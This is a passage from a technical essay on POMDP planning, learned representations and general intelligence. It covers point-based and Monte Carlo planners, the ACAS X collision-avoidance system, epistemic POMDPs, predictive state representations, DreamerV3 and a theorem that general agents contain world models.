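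Kaelbling also warned against reading too much into changes of fashion. When progress stops, she said, AI researchers change problems as well as methods. Her example was expert systems, which were supposed to reproduce the judgement of, say, a steel-mill operator from rules the operator dictated. Researchers didn't find a better way to do this and mostly moved on to other problems. When Fridman suggested that they had only set the problem aside, Kaelbling agreed and added that they might also have decided it was malformed. A method may therefore fall out of use because it failed or because researchers stopped working on the problem it addressed.

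Kaelbling thinks expert systems failed mainly because people cannot explain how they make decisions. Hand-written POMDPs could run into a similar problem, because a person has to describe how the world behaves. That is sometimes easier than describing one's own judgement, but not always.

Kaelbling does not claim that POMDP planning is enough for general intelligence. She said it would be a mistake to treat all of human life as a planning problem, and she sees no reason to expect one algorithm to do everything. She also sees the choice between planning with a model and learning a policy directly as a computational trade-off. A model and a planner together act as a policy, because they also turn a situation into an action. They may use less memory but take longer to produce an answer, which is a serious drawback when riding a unicycle but a minor one when doing algebra.

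Michael Littman, her co-author on the 1998 paper, was also sceptical that existing methods would suffice. The blogger jefftk (2017) reports in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that in July 2017 Littman did not think deep neural networks and RL could produce human-level AI without new ideas about how intelligence works. He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected, because results he tried to replicate often depended on getting several settings in just the right range. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that more computing power would yield more intelligence, as if intelligence were a physical quantity. Littman said this before today's large language models existed, so his views should carry little weight as a judgement on later systems.

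### Planning only for beliefs that can occur

Kaelbling's defence depends on whether approximation works. In *Point-based value iteration*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) gave two reasons why exact planners fail on larger problems. With more states, the planner has to cover a larger space of beliefs (the "curse of dimensionality"). The number of possible sequences of actions and observations also grows exponentially with the number of steps (the "curse of history"). They argued that the curse of history is usually the bigger obstacle, because the number of histories a planner keeps predicts its running time far better than the number of states does.

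Most beliefs never occur, however. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at 0.5 can reach a belief of 0.85 or 0.97 by listening, but never 0.6. An exact planner works out what to do at 0.6 anyway. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) plans only for a small set of beliefs that the agent could reach:

1. The set starts with the agent's initial belief.
2. For each belief in the set, the planner finds the best plan that starts with a single action and then, after each possible observation, continues with a plan it has already stored. It keeps one plan per belief.
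3. It repeats step 2 to look further ahead.
4. It simulates each action once from each belief in the set, and adds the resulting belief that is furthest from those it already has.
5. It returns to step 2 with the larger set, and continues until time runs out.

Suppose the set contains the belief that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and the stored plans are the three single actions. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left again, its belief rises to 0.97 and the best stored plan is to open the right-hand door. If it hears the tiger on the right, its belief returns to 0.5 and the best stored plan is to listen. Ignoring discounting, this two-step plan earns 7.35 points on average if the tiger is on the left and loses 16.85 if it is on the right. Its value at the current belief is

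0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85 = 3.72

Listening twice whatever happens would be worth −2, and opening the right-hand door at once and then listening would be worth −7.5. The planner stores the pair 7.35 and −16.85, not only the 3.72, so it can value the same plan at a belief of 0.9, where it is worth 4.93, even though 0.9 is not in the set. Planning for a few beliefs can therefore produce sensible behaviour at others nearby.

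Pineau and colleagues tested PBVI on Tag, a game in which a robot hunts an opponent that it can see only when both are in the same square. The opponent moves away 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. Tag has 870 states, about ten times as many as most POMDPs researchers had tried by then, and one step of exact planning could generate over 10²⁰ plans before any pruning. PBVI found a good policy, but QMDP did not. QMDP is a faster approximation that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next action.

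PBVI also has a bound on its error, which depends on how densely the chosen beliefs cover the reachable ones. But the other curse, the number of states, remained. The computation for each update grows with the square of that number, and thirty yes-or-no features produce about a billion states, far more than 870.

### Planning by simulation

In 2010, Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* introduced POMCP, a planning algorithm that never goes through the list of states. It needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. POMCP replaces the exact belief with a collection of sampled states, called particles. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being there.

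POMCP searches a tree of possible futures in the same way as MC-AIXI-CTW, except that it starts each simulation from a randomly chosen particle and uses the simulator in place of a learned model. Inside the tree, it takes the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c√(log N(h)/N(ha))

Here h is the history so far, V(ha) is the average reward that followed when earlier simulations took action a at that point, N(h) is the number of simulations that reached h, and N(ha) is the number that then took a. The square root is a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. After 100 simulations, an action tried 10 times gets three times the bonus of one tried 90 times. The constant c sets the bonus's weight.

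After the agent acts and receives a real observation, POMCP draws particles and runs each through the simulator with the action the agent took. It keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one, and continues until it has enough particles. This approximates the belief update without calculating it explicitly. Suppose the particles are evenly split between tiger-left and tiger-right, and the agent hears the tiger on the left. The simulated sound matches 85% of the time for tiger-left particles and 15% of the time for tiger-right ones, so the surviving particles are split about 85 to 15, as the exact rule requires.

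Silver and Veness tested POMCP on Rocksample, in which a robot on Mars must find out which rocks are valuable, sample them and leave the map. The table shows the average discounted reward on maps of three sizes. SARSOP is the planner that Kurniawati and colleagues developed from the point-based approach.

| Map and number of rocks | States | POMCP | Simulation without a search tree | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
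| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 20.71 | 9.46 | 21.39 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 20.01 | 8.70 | 21.56 |
| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 15.32 | 7.56 | could not run |

POMCP had one second per action, while SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance and a compact description of the problem. With four seconds per action, POMCP matched SARSOP on the middle map. The largest map had no strong planner for comparison, so it is unclear how far POMCP's score of 15.32 falls short of the best possible score.

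Two other tests were much larger. In a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states, POMCP took on average over 50 fewer moves than random play to sink all the ships, although simulation without a tree did almost as well. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, POMCP scored 260 on average, against 130 for simulation without a tree. These results are strong evidence for Kaelbling's claim that approximate planning can be useful even when the worst case is intractable. The number of simulations POMCP needs depends on how hard the problem is, and having many states does not by itself make a problem hard.

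Silver and Veness also prove that the search converges on the best policy if the belief is correct and the number of steps is finite. This is close to the kind of guarantee Kaelbling wanted, but it holds only in the long run. On some problems, the search focuses too early on actions that look good and can need an impractical number of simulations to recover.

Veness, a co-author of POMCP, told Ortega in 2014 that POMDPs work well only in known environments. His work on POMCP is consistent with that view, because its simulator contains the rules of the game. MC-AIXI-CTW, which he had helped to develop a year before POMCP, had to learn the rules of a similar Pac-Man game from experience, and never learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. POMCP's designers programmed in a preference for doing so, along with one for avoiding ghosts at other times, and its average score rose above 300.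 They also wrote special rules for Battleship and Pac-Man to generate new particles when the old ones ran short.

POMCP therefore answers the objection about computation much better than the objection about narrowness. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) addressed narrowness in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* by extending POMCP to Bayes-adaptive models, so that an agent could learn the model as it acted. They acknowledged that accurate POMDP models are difficult to construct and that existing methods for the Bayes-adaptive version were impractical for any non-trivial problem.

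### Aircraft and robots

The most consequential use of these methods may be in preventing mid-air collisions. The older system on airliners uses many hand-written rules to tell pilots when to climb or descend. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer, Kaelbling and colleagues investigated a different approach, in which engineers supply models of how the aircraft moves, how accurate its sensors are and how an intruder behaves, and a planner generates the avoidance logic. A new sensor then requires a new sensor model but not a new algorithm. The method is still narrow, but less so than writing new rules for every combination of aircraft and sensor.

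The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) follows this approach. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its decision logic in a POMDP framework, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the version for transport aircraft, and the International Civil Aviation Organization ratified it in November 2022.

ACAS X relies on a drastic approximation. Its designers solve a fully observed MDP in advance and store the solution in a table. In flight, the system keeps a probability distribution over the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft and uses it to weight the table's entries. This is close to the QMDP shortcut that failed in Tag. It probably works here because the sensors, like the lasers on Kaelbling's self-driving car, supply new readings whatever the pilot does, so the system rarely has to act just to gather information.

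Work on ACAS X continues. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods that have passed rigorous validation and won regulators' approval, and presents them as case studies for other safety-critical systems. Reliable Robotics, which develops uncrewed aircraft, assessed a version called ACAS Xr near airports under an FAA contract from September 2024 to September 2025. Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) reports that the flights used remote pilots and simulated aircraft, and that the FAA will use the data as it finalises certification standards.

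Roboticists also continue to develop planners for POMDPs. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, work on methods that plan while the robot acts and carry out many calculations at once. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) takes up a search-and-rescue task in an unfamiliar building, where the robot has to use noisy measurements to work out where it is, where the landmarks are and which of them have a victim nearby. Rao-Blackwellization reduces the computation required by sampling some of the unknown quantities and calculating the rest exactly.

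Such work shows that POMDPs remain useful to engineers who can describe a task in advance, but not that the same methods will produce a robot that can handle tasks nobody described.

### Conversation

Spoken dialogue was once another promising use of POMDPs. A telephone system that helps callers find a restaurant can never be sure what a caller said. If the speech recogniser gives "Thai" a probability of 0.6 and "Turkish" 0.4, the system can search for Thai restaurants at once or ask the caller to confirm. Asking takes time but improves the system's belief, as listening does in the tiger problem.

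Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, reviewed the approach when it was a leading line of research. They said it coped better with recognition errors and reduced the work of writing dialogue rules by hand. Exact solutions were intractable here too, so practical systems used approximations. Young (2014), in *Statistical Approaches to Open-domain Spoken Dialogue System*, described how a system could learn all the functions it needed from data and reward, and set the goal of conversation on any subject.

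Moving a policy from one subject to another was difficult because designers defined the states and actions separately for each. Wang, Stylianou and colleagues partly solved this by describing states and actions in terms that did not mention the subject. They trained a policy on restaurant search and used it to sell laptops, where it did almost as well as a policy trained on conversations about laptops. The two tasks are similar, since both involve narrowing down a list to suit a customer, but the result shows that a POMDP policy can work on a task other than the one it was trained on.

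Large language models have since taken over most of this work. They can talk about restaurants, laptops and almost anything else without a designer listing the user's possible goals for each subject. Dialogue systems with hand-designed states did not develop into systems that could hold open-ended conversations, which supports the scaling reading of "dead end" in their case. The support is only moderate, because researchers switched to a better method before anyone had found the limits of the old one.

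It gives little support to the contribution reading. A language model asked to "book a table for Friday" still does not know how many people are coming, and it has to choose between asking and guessing. Users' intentions are still hidden, so the problem that Young and colleagues worked on has outlasted their method. Whether any of their techniques influenced the training of language models is a separate historical question. Both can involve learning from reward, but that similarity is not enough to show influence.

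Engineers can write down how aircraft move and test the resulting collision-avoidance table against millions of simulated encounters, but conversation covers too many subjects for anyone to model by hand. This difference also helps explain why hand-written models have lasted in collision avoidance but not in conversation. The critics would expect such models to last where the world is simple enough to describe.

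### Why new tasks create hidden states

Another argument links partial observability directly to generality. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on a limited set of situations faces a POMDP whenever it meets a new one, even if it can see everything in it.

They imagine a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can peek into every enclosure until it finds them, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows where they are. The robot can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so reading the map earns more reward and RL trains the robot to do that. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. The otters' location isn't hidden in the usual sense, because the map shows it, but the robot doesn't know how to read this particular map.

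Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is something the agent does not know about its environment. They define it in terms of the MDPs that are consistent with the agent's training data D:

- At the start of each episode, chance selects one MDP, M, according to its probability given D.
- The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state within M.
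- The agent observes s but not M, and M stays the same until the episode ends.

If the real environment comes from the distribution that the agent assumed before training, a policy π has the same expected score in the epistemic POMDP as in the new environment:

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best policy for generalising from the training data.

A guessing game shows how much this can matter. An agent sees a picture of a garment and has to name it. Each wrong guess costs one point, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose that, for a new picture, its training supports "shirt" with probability 0.6 and "coat" with probability 0.4, and that the game stops after 20 guesses. The expected scores of three policies are as follows:

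| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | −8.0 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" 55% of the time | −0.98 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that is wrong | −0.4 |

All three policies can get perfect scores on the training images, because the agent has learned those labels and doesn't need a second guess. Standard RL therefore doesn't favor the third policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on a game of this kind, using a standard set of clothing images. When it guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated that guess at every step. Versions that switched to random guesses or eliminated wrong answers did better on new images and no worse on the training images.

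The problem arises in RL because the agent acts repeatedly and can learn from what happens. It does not arise in ordinary image classification, where the system gets only one guess and should choose the most likely label. In general, the best policy needs memory, even when every MDP the agent might be in has a best policy that needs none. It may also include actions that are not the best choice in any of those MDPs, such as peeking, which is not the best choice for a robot that knows how to read the map.

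Ghosh and colleagues then built a practical method called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. They trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically, and tested it on new levels. It scored higher than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO became worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, while LEEP did not.

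These experiments support the diagnosis more than they support any traditional POMDP method. LEEP's policies have no memory and keep no belief about which MDP they are in. Instead, they hedge between possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude approximation. They chose four games in which earlier agents were known to generalise badly, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

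A limit that matters more for general intelligence is that the theoretical result assumes the new environment is drawn from the agent's prior distribution over environments. New levels of a maze game fit that assumption well, but a task that nobody foresaw may not, and an agent that gave such a task no probability would gain nothing from solving its epistemic POMDP perfectly. The argument shows that a general agent has to act under uncertainty about which task it faces, but it doesn't specify which tasks the agent should consider.

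However, it counts against the view that learned representations are all that is missing. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations cannot fully solve the problem, which comes partly from training the agent as if it were in an MDP. A better representation would help the robot read more maps, but as long as it misreads some, it also needs a way to decide when to peek.

### Agents built on language models

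Researchers now often describe the tasks of language-model agents as POMDPs too. For an agent that operates a computer, the hidden state includes the contents of files it has not opened, the actions are commands, and the observations are the text that comes back.

Much of this is notation. Kaelbling argues for adopting a stance because it makes algorithms available, but a typical language-model agent uses none of the algorithms in this section. It chooses its next action from a transcript of what has happened, with no table of probabilities and no explicit belief to update. This makes it closer to the history-based agents that Veness recommended. Robotics has a similar division between describing a problem and solving it. *MEMBOT* (2025) presents robot tasks with unreliable sensors as POMDPs and discusses recurrent networks and transformers (the type of network behind most language models)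 as ways to give the robot a learned memory.

The description matters when it changes how people train or test an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old backup, and the disk holds two folders with similar names. The agent can find out which one to delete by listing their contents, which changes nothing on the disk. A test in which the instructions always name the exact folder cannot measure whether the agent would check. The epistemic POMDP also suggests testing what an agent does after a command fails. The agent might treat the failure as evidence about the system and try something else, or it might repeat the command, as the DQN agent repeated its wrong label.

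## The case that a general agent must learn its own representations

POMCP can plan in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, but only after a person has written a simulator of the game. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that such preparation hides a large part of the problem of general intelligence. His main example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself. AlphaZero receives the board as an 8 × 8 array in which each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and it chooses from the legal moves. People designed this format and left out everything irrelevant to chess.

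A robot that plays chess with a camera and an arm has no such array. The array takes at most 237 bits, while one uncompressed colour image of 640 × 480 pixels takes about 7.4 million. The image also changes with the lighting, the viewing angle and the style of the pieces, even when the position on the board stays the same. The robot's actions are motor commands rather than chess moves such as "pawn to e4".

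### The argument and its premises

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that can do many kinds of task needs rich sensors and actuators.
2. Many of those tasks are feasible only in a much smaller space that contains what matters for the task.
3. No designer will be there to supply that space for every task.
4. The agent therefore has to construct it.

James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022) argue in *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* that no designer can program an agent in advance for every task it may meet, or accompany it for the rest of its life to describe new ones. *Open-Ended Learning* similarly requires robots to build new sets of states and actions as they go by transforming the ones they already have.

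Konidaris models everything the robot can sense and do as one very large MDP. For each task, the robot needs a smaller MDP with its own states (a state abstraction) and its own actions (an action abstraction). He notes that assuming the robot can observe the full state is too strong, but his argument does not depend on hidden states, because a robot that saw everything would still have to find the chess position in the image.

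The premise about sensors and actuators is the safest. It holds even for language models, many of which do a wide range of tasks with text alone, because text is also a very large space. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten fragments.

The premise about small spaces is plausible, though Konidaris puts it strongly when he calls such a representation the only computationally feasible way for a general AI to learn chess. *The Value of Abstraction* (2019) makes the weaker claim that agents with limited memory, time and data can benefit from abstraction. The best reason to accept at least the weaker claim is that some tasks are long. A robot that sends 20 commands a second to its motors makes 12,000 choices in ten minutes, while a chess player might make 40 moves in a game. Kaelbling gave a similar reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast. She said that nobody can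 plan a PhD in terms of images and the forces on each joint, so a planner has to reduce both the number of states and the number of steps.

DQN seems to be a counterexample, since it learned to play Atari games from raw pixels without a separate stage of abstraction. Konidaris replies that a deep network passes its input through several layers and chooses actions using only the last one, so it probably succeeds partly because it learns an abstraction. This is a reasonable reading of DQN, but if every successful deep network counts as having built an abstract representation, the argument gives no reason to prefer the more explicit methods that Konidaris works on.

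Building a small space also takes computation. Konidaris reports that finding the smallest model that preserves a task's behaviour is NP-hard, as is even a simple version of choosing the best set of skills, and that badly chosen skills can slow learning. If an agent needs the representation for only one task, building it may take more computation than it saves. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore wants an abstraction to allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient for the agent to construct, and reduce the time spent on planning or learning.

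The premise about designers is the weakest. No designer can write a model for every task, but an agent can get help in other ways. People usually learn chess by being told how each of the six kinds of piece moves, rather than by working out the rules from watching the board. A designer can also build in something useful for many tasks, such as the assumption that the world contains objects. So the argument works against models that someone must write anew for each task, but it does not show that an agent must learn every part of its representation by itself.

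### Building symbols from skills

*Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes one way for an agent to build such a space. It relies on an earlier result by Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez that an agent's skills determine which states it needs to distinguish. To plan with a skill, the agent has to know which states the skill can start from and which it may end in. Symbols for those two sets are enough to tell whether a sequence of skills will work, so the agent can ignore all other differences between states.

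His example is a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It starts with five skills: moving its gripper above box 1, moving it above box 2, positioning its fingers around the apple, grasping and releasing. From these it can derive a small set of symbols, such as whether it is holding the apple. It then notices that grasping always follows positioning, so it merges them into one skill, "grab apple", and needs fewer symbols. After another round, it has one skill, "swap apple", and two symbols, "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2", so its plan no longer includes the details of the arm. The hierarchy can waste time, because an agent whose problem requires fine detail may search every higher level before it reaches the one it needs.

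James and colleagues tested whether representations of this kind carry over to new tasks. In the Treasure Game, an agent searches a maze with ladders, levers and locked doors. They had it learn rules based on what it senses around itself, because such rules stay the same from maze to maze. In each new maze, it only had to learn how the rules applied to particular locations. As the agent completed more of the ten levels, it needed less experience to learn an accurate model.

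They also used five Minecraft levels, each with five rooms. The agent grouped objects into types by how its skills affected them, so a door it could open and a chest it could not became different types. For breaking a gold block, it could reuse what it had learned about how the block looked before and after, and had to relearn only the block's location.

These results are good evidence that learned representations can save effort on related tasks, but weaker evidence that an agent can do without a designer. James and colleagues gave the Minecraft agent skills such as walking to an item, along with a separate image of each object. These inputs already defined what counted as an item, a large part of the abstraction the agent was supposed to find.

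### A state made of predictions

James and colleagues model each task as if the agent could observe its state. When the state is hidden, the agent has to construct a representation from its history. In a predictive state representation (PSR), the state is a set of predictions about what the agent would observe if it took certain actions. Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, call a sequence of actions and observations a test. A set of tests is core if their probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every other test.

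The tiger problem shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the agent will hear the tiger on the left if it listens now. With no information, p is 0.5. The probability of hearing left and then right is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 wherever the tiger is, and the agent can learn this number by counting pairs of sounds. After it hears the tiger on the left, the new prediction is

p′ = 1 − 0.1275/p

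This raises p from 0.5 to 0.745 after one sound and to 0.829 after two. A belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left implies the same 0.745 (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), so the prediction contains the same information as the belief. But the agent can check p against experience, and it never has to assume that a hidden tiger exists with two possible positions.

Boots and colleagues learn such a model in three steps:

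1. They collect many short sequences of actions and observations, and measure how often each kind of past occurs with each kind of future.
2. They use singular value decomposition, a standard method for compressing a matrix, to find the few combinations of these measurements that best capture how the past predicts the future. The values of these combinations become the state.
3. They calculate how each action and observation changes the state.

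If a small enough state can describe the system, the estimates converge on the correct model as the data grow. The usual method for learning a POMDP's hidden states has no such guarantee, because it can get stuck on a poor model.

They tested this on a simulated robot in a square room with coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot had no map and saw only a 16 × 16 colour image, or 768 numbers. From 10,000 random seven-step sequences, the algorithm learned a state of five numbers that reflected the layout of the room. They then used a variant of point-based value iteration to plan a route to a close view of the blue wall. The robot got there in 78 of 100 trials, by routes close to the shortest. In the other 22, it got stuck turning back and forth.

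This supports both sides of the debate. The critics are right that the agent did better with a learned state than it could have with no model, and no designer had to list the robot's possible positions. But the planner came from POMDP research and needed little change, which is evidence against the contribution reading of "dead end". The model covers one room, and another room would need new data.

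PSRs are also more expressive than finite POMDPs. Boots and colleagues note that some systems have a finite PSR but no finite-state POMDP. But in the linear PSRs they use, each possible count of Laurent's green lights needs its own core test, so the state still grows with the largest count.

### Memory in a recurrent network

A recurrent network takes a less structured approach. At each step it updates a list of numbers, h, from the previous list, the last action and the new observation:

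h_t = f(h_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

Training adjusts the function f so that the agent earns more reward. Nothing requires h to be a belief state or a set of predictions. In the tiger problem, h could be a simple counter of sounds.

For years, researchers found that recurrent model-free RL did worse than methods designed for particular kinds of POMDP, such as tasks whose rules change from one episode to the next. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, concluded that much of the gap came from how people had implemented it. Their implementation used separate recurrent networks for choosing actions and for evaluating them, and they tuned settings such as how much history to train on. It outperformed the specialised methods on 18 of the 21 tasks they compared.

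This weakens the case for designing a new algorithm for each kind of hidden state. Its implications for general intelligence are less clear, because each task still had its own newly trained agent. The importance of implementation also fits Littman's complaint that deep learning is brittle.

### Learning inside a world model

DreamerV3 combines a recurrent memory with a world model, a learned predictor of what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. It repeats the following cycle:

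1. The agent acts for a while and stores what it observed, did and earned.
2. A recurrent network updates its memory from the last action and the last compact code, and predicts the next code before it receives the next image.
3. An encoder looks at the new image and produces the actual code.
4. Other parts of the model use the memory and the code to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. Training reduces the errors in all these predictions.
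5. The model then generates imagined sequences of 15 steps, with no real images. One network learns to estimate the future reward in these sequences, and another learns to choose actions that increase it.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble a belief update, except that DreamerV3 learns what the states are.

Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect a diamond in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools, smelt iron and find a diamond underground, with most of the world out of sight. This is a much harder test of learned representations than the robot's task in the square room.

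The agent had some help. It received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, could craft an item with a single command, and could break blocks faster than in the normal game. It trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at Minecraft's usual speed. James and colleagues' agent needed far less experience in its simpler Minecraft levels, but only because people had already given it the skills.

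DreamerV3 therefore removes the need for a hand-written model and most of the tuning for each task, but it still has to be trained separately for each one. The network that finds diamonds cannot control a simulated walking robot until someone trains a new copy. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model, has the same limitation.

### Whether a general agent must contain a world model

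These systems show that an agent can learn a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions it must. If an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, anyone who observes its choices can use them to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules do not change.
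- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. A goal may also offer a choice between several sequences of stages.

The proof gives the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose a sticking door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. An experimenter asks the robot to push the door 100 times, after first turning left to bet that it will open at most k times or right to bet that it will open more than k times. A competent robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large, and it switches at around k = 30. The experimenter can therefore work out the 30% by varying k and watching only the robot's first move. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete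 model.

If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table shows what this implies for some values of n and δ.

| Stages in the longest goals (n) | Largest error when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 | Largest error when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 | Largest error when P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
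| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent must still contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. With goals of 101 stages, the bound on the model's error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model, even if it acts perfectly. In experiments, they recovered accurate models from agents that were much less competent than the proof assumes.

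The theorem supports part of the case for learned representations, because an agent that is general in this sense must have learned a model if nobody gave it one. But the theorem applies equally to an agent with a hand-written model and a good planner. It also takes the list of states as given, so it doesn't explain how an agent could find the chess position in an image. And although someone could extract the information in a model from the agent's choices, the agent need not contain that information as a separate model that it uses to plan.

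Of the theorem's assumptions, full observability matters most for the debate about POMDPs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that act with some randomness. It also proves that agents with less general abilities contain enough information to compute a model. But if two hidden states produce the same observations whatever the agent does, its choices cannot reveal which one is real. Any method that recovers a model from an agent's choices can therefore guarantee at most a model of what the agent will observe, such as a PSR.

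If the world is much larger than the agent, as Javed and Sutton assume, the theorem also implies that the agent cannot be competent at every long-horizon goal, because it cannot store an accurate model of the whole world.

### Intelligence without representation

The best-known objection comes from the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). According to Richens and colleagues, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from an agent that senses and acts without learning an explicit representation. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to motors. One of them, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans without a central map or plan.

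Brooks's approach avoids having to build and maintain a model, and a robot that looks again whenever it needs to know something cannot be misled by an outdated map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks, and this success largely supports Brooks's view. But there is growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly, and they must do so if the theorem's conditions hold.

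The theorem is a good answer to the claim that a general agent needs no model of any kind. It is a weaker answer to Brooks's design advice, because an engineer could follow that advice and still build an agent whose behaviour encodes a model. The robot Herbert is not a counterexample, because collecting cans is a single task and most of its steps depend on what is immediately in front of the robot.

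Partial observability is a more direct problem for Brooks. A robot among corridors that look alike needs memory to tell them apart, and that memory represents something the robot cannot currently see.

### Learners and solvers

Even if a general agent needs learned representations, they may not be enough. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) contrasts learners, which acquire a behaviour from experience, with solvers, which compute an answer from a description of the problem. DQN is a learner and POMCP is a solver. A learner is slow to train but fast to respond afterwards, and it can handle a new problem only if it has experience of related ones. A solver needs no training and can handle any problem of the right form, but it has to compute each move before making it, and someone has to supply the model.

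Geffner illustrates this with Atari games, in which a solver called IW(1) performs about as well as DQN. IW(1) uses the game's emulator to try out sequences of moves, and discards any state that contains nothing new. In one version, a state counts as new if any of the console's 128 bytes of memory has a value it has not yet had during the search. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search can keep at most 128 × 256 = 32,768 states. A later version judges novelty from the screen and takes about half a second per move. It needs no training for each new game, but it cannot play without the emulator.

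Another of Geffner's examples shows how much a solver's generality can depend on the representation. The task is to move a marker onto a green block hidden somewhere among stacks of other blocks. The controller can observe only whether the marker is on a green block, another block or neither, and whether it is at table level. A planner solved one arrangement and produced a controller with two internal states that works for any number of blocks in any arrangement. The controller involved no training, but it uses observations that a person chose.

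Geffner agrees with Konidaris about what is missing. He lists learning a problem's variables, such as the moving objects in an Atari game, among the main open challenges, along with learning models from partial observations. But he thinks a general system would also need a solver that uses these variables and models to work out what to do. AlphaZero supports this, since it had an ideal representation of chess from the start and still relied on search to improve its play. It trained a network to imitate the results of its own search, then used the improved network to guide the next search.

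One of his objections to learners was that neural networks accept only inputs of a fixed size, so they cannot handle problems with any number of blocks. This objection is weaker now, because modern language models accept inputs of very different lengths, up to a limit. Many also produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes learners harder to distinguish from solvers. His point that a learner depends on related experience is harder to dismiss. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes deep RL's limited transfer and heavy data requirements to its failure to form sufficiently general abstractions, though it identifies no barrier in principle to fixing this.

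### What to build in

Kaelbling objects to learning everything for a more practical reason. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she considered the view that the best way forward is to train one gigantic network end to end. She found this hard to argue against, except that it would take a great deal of data and many broken robots. The only remedy is to restrict what the system can learn by building in structure that suits the problem.

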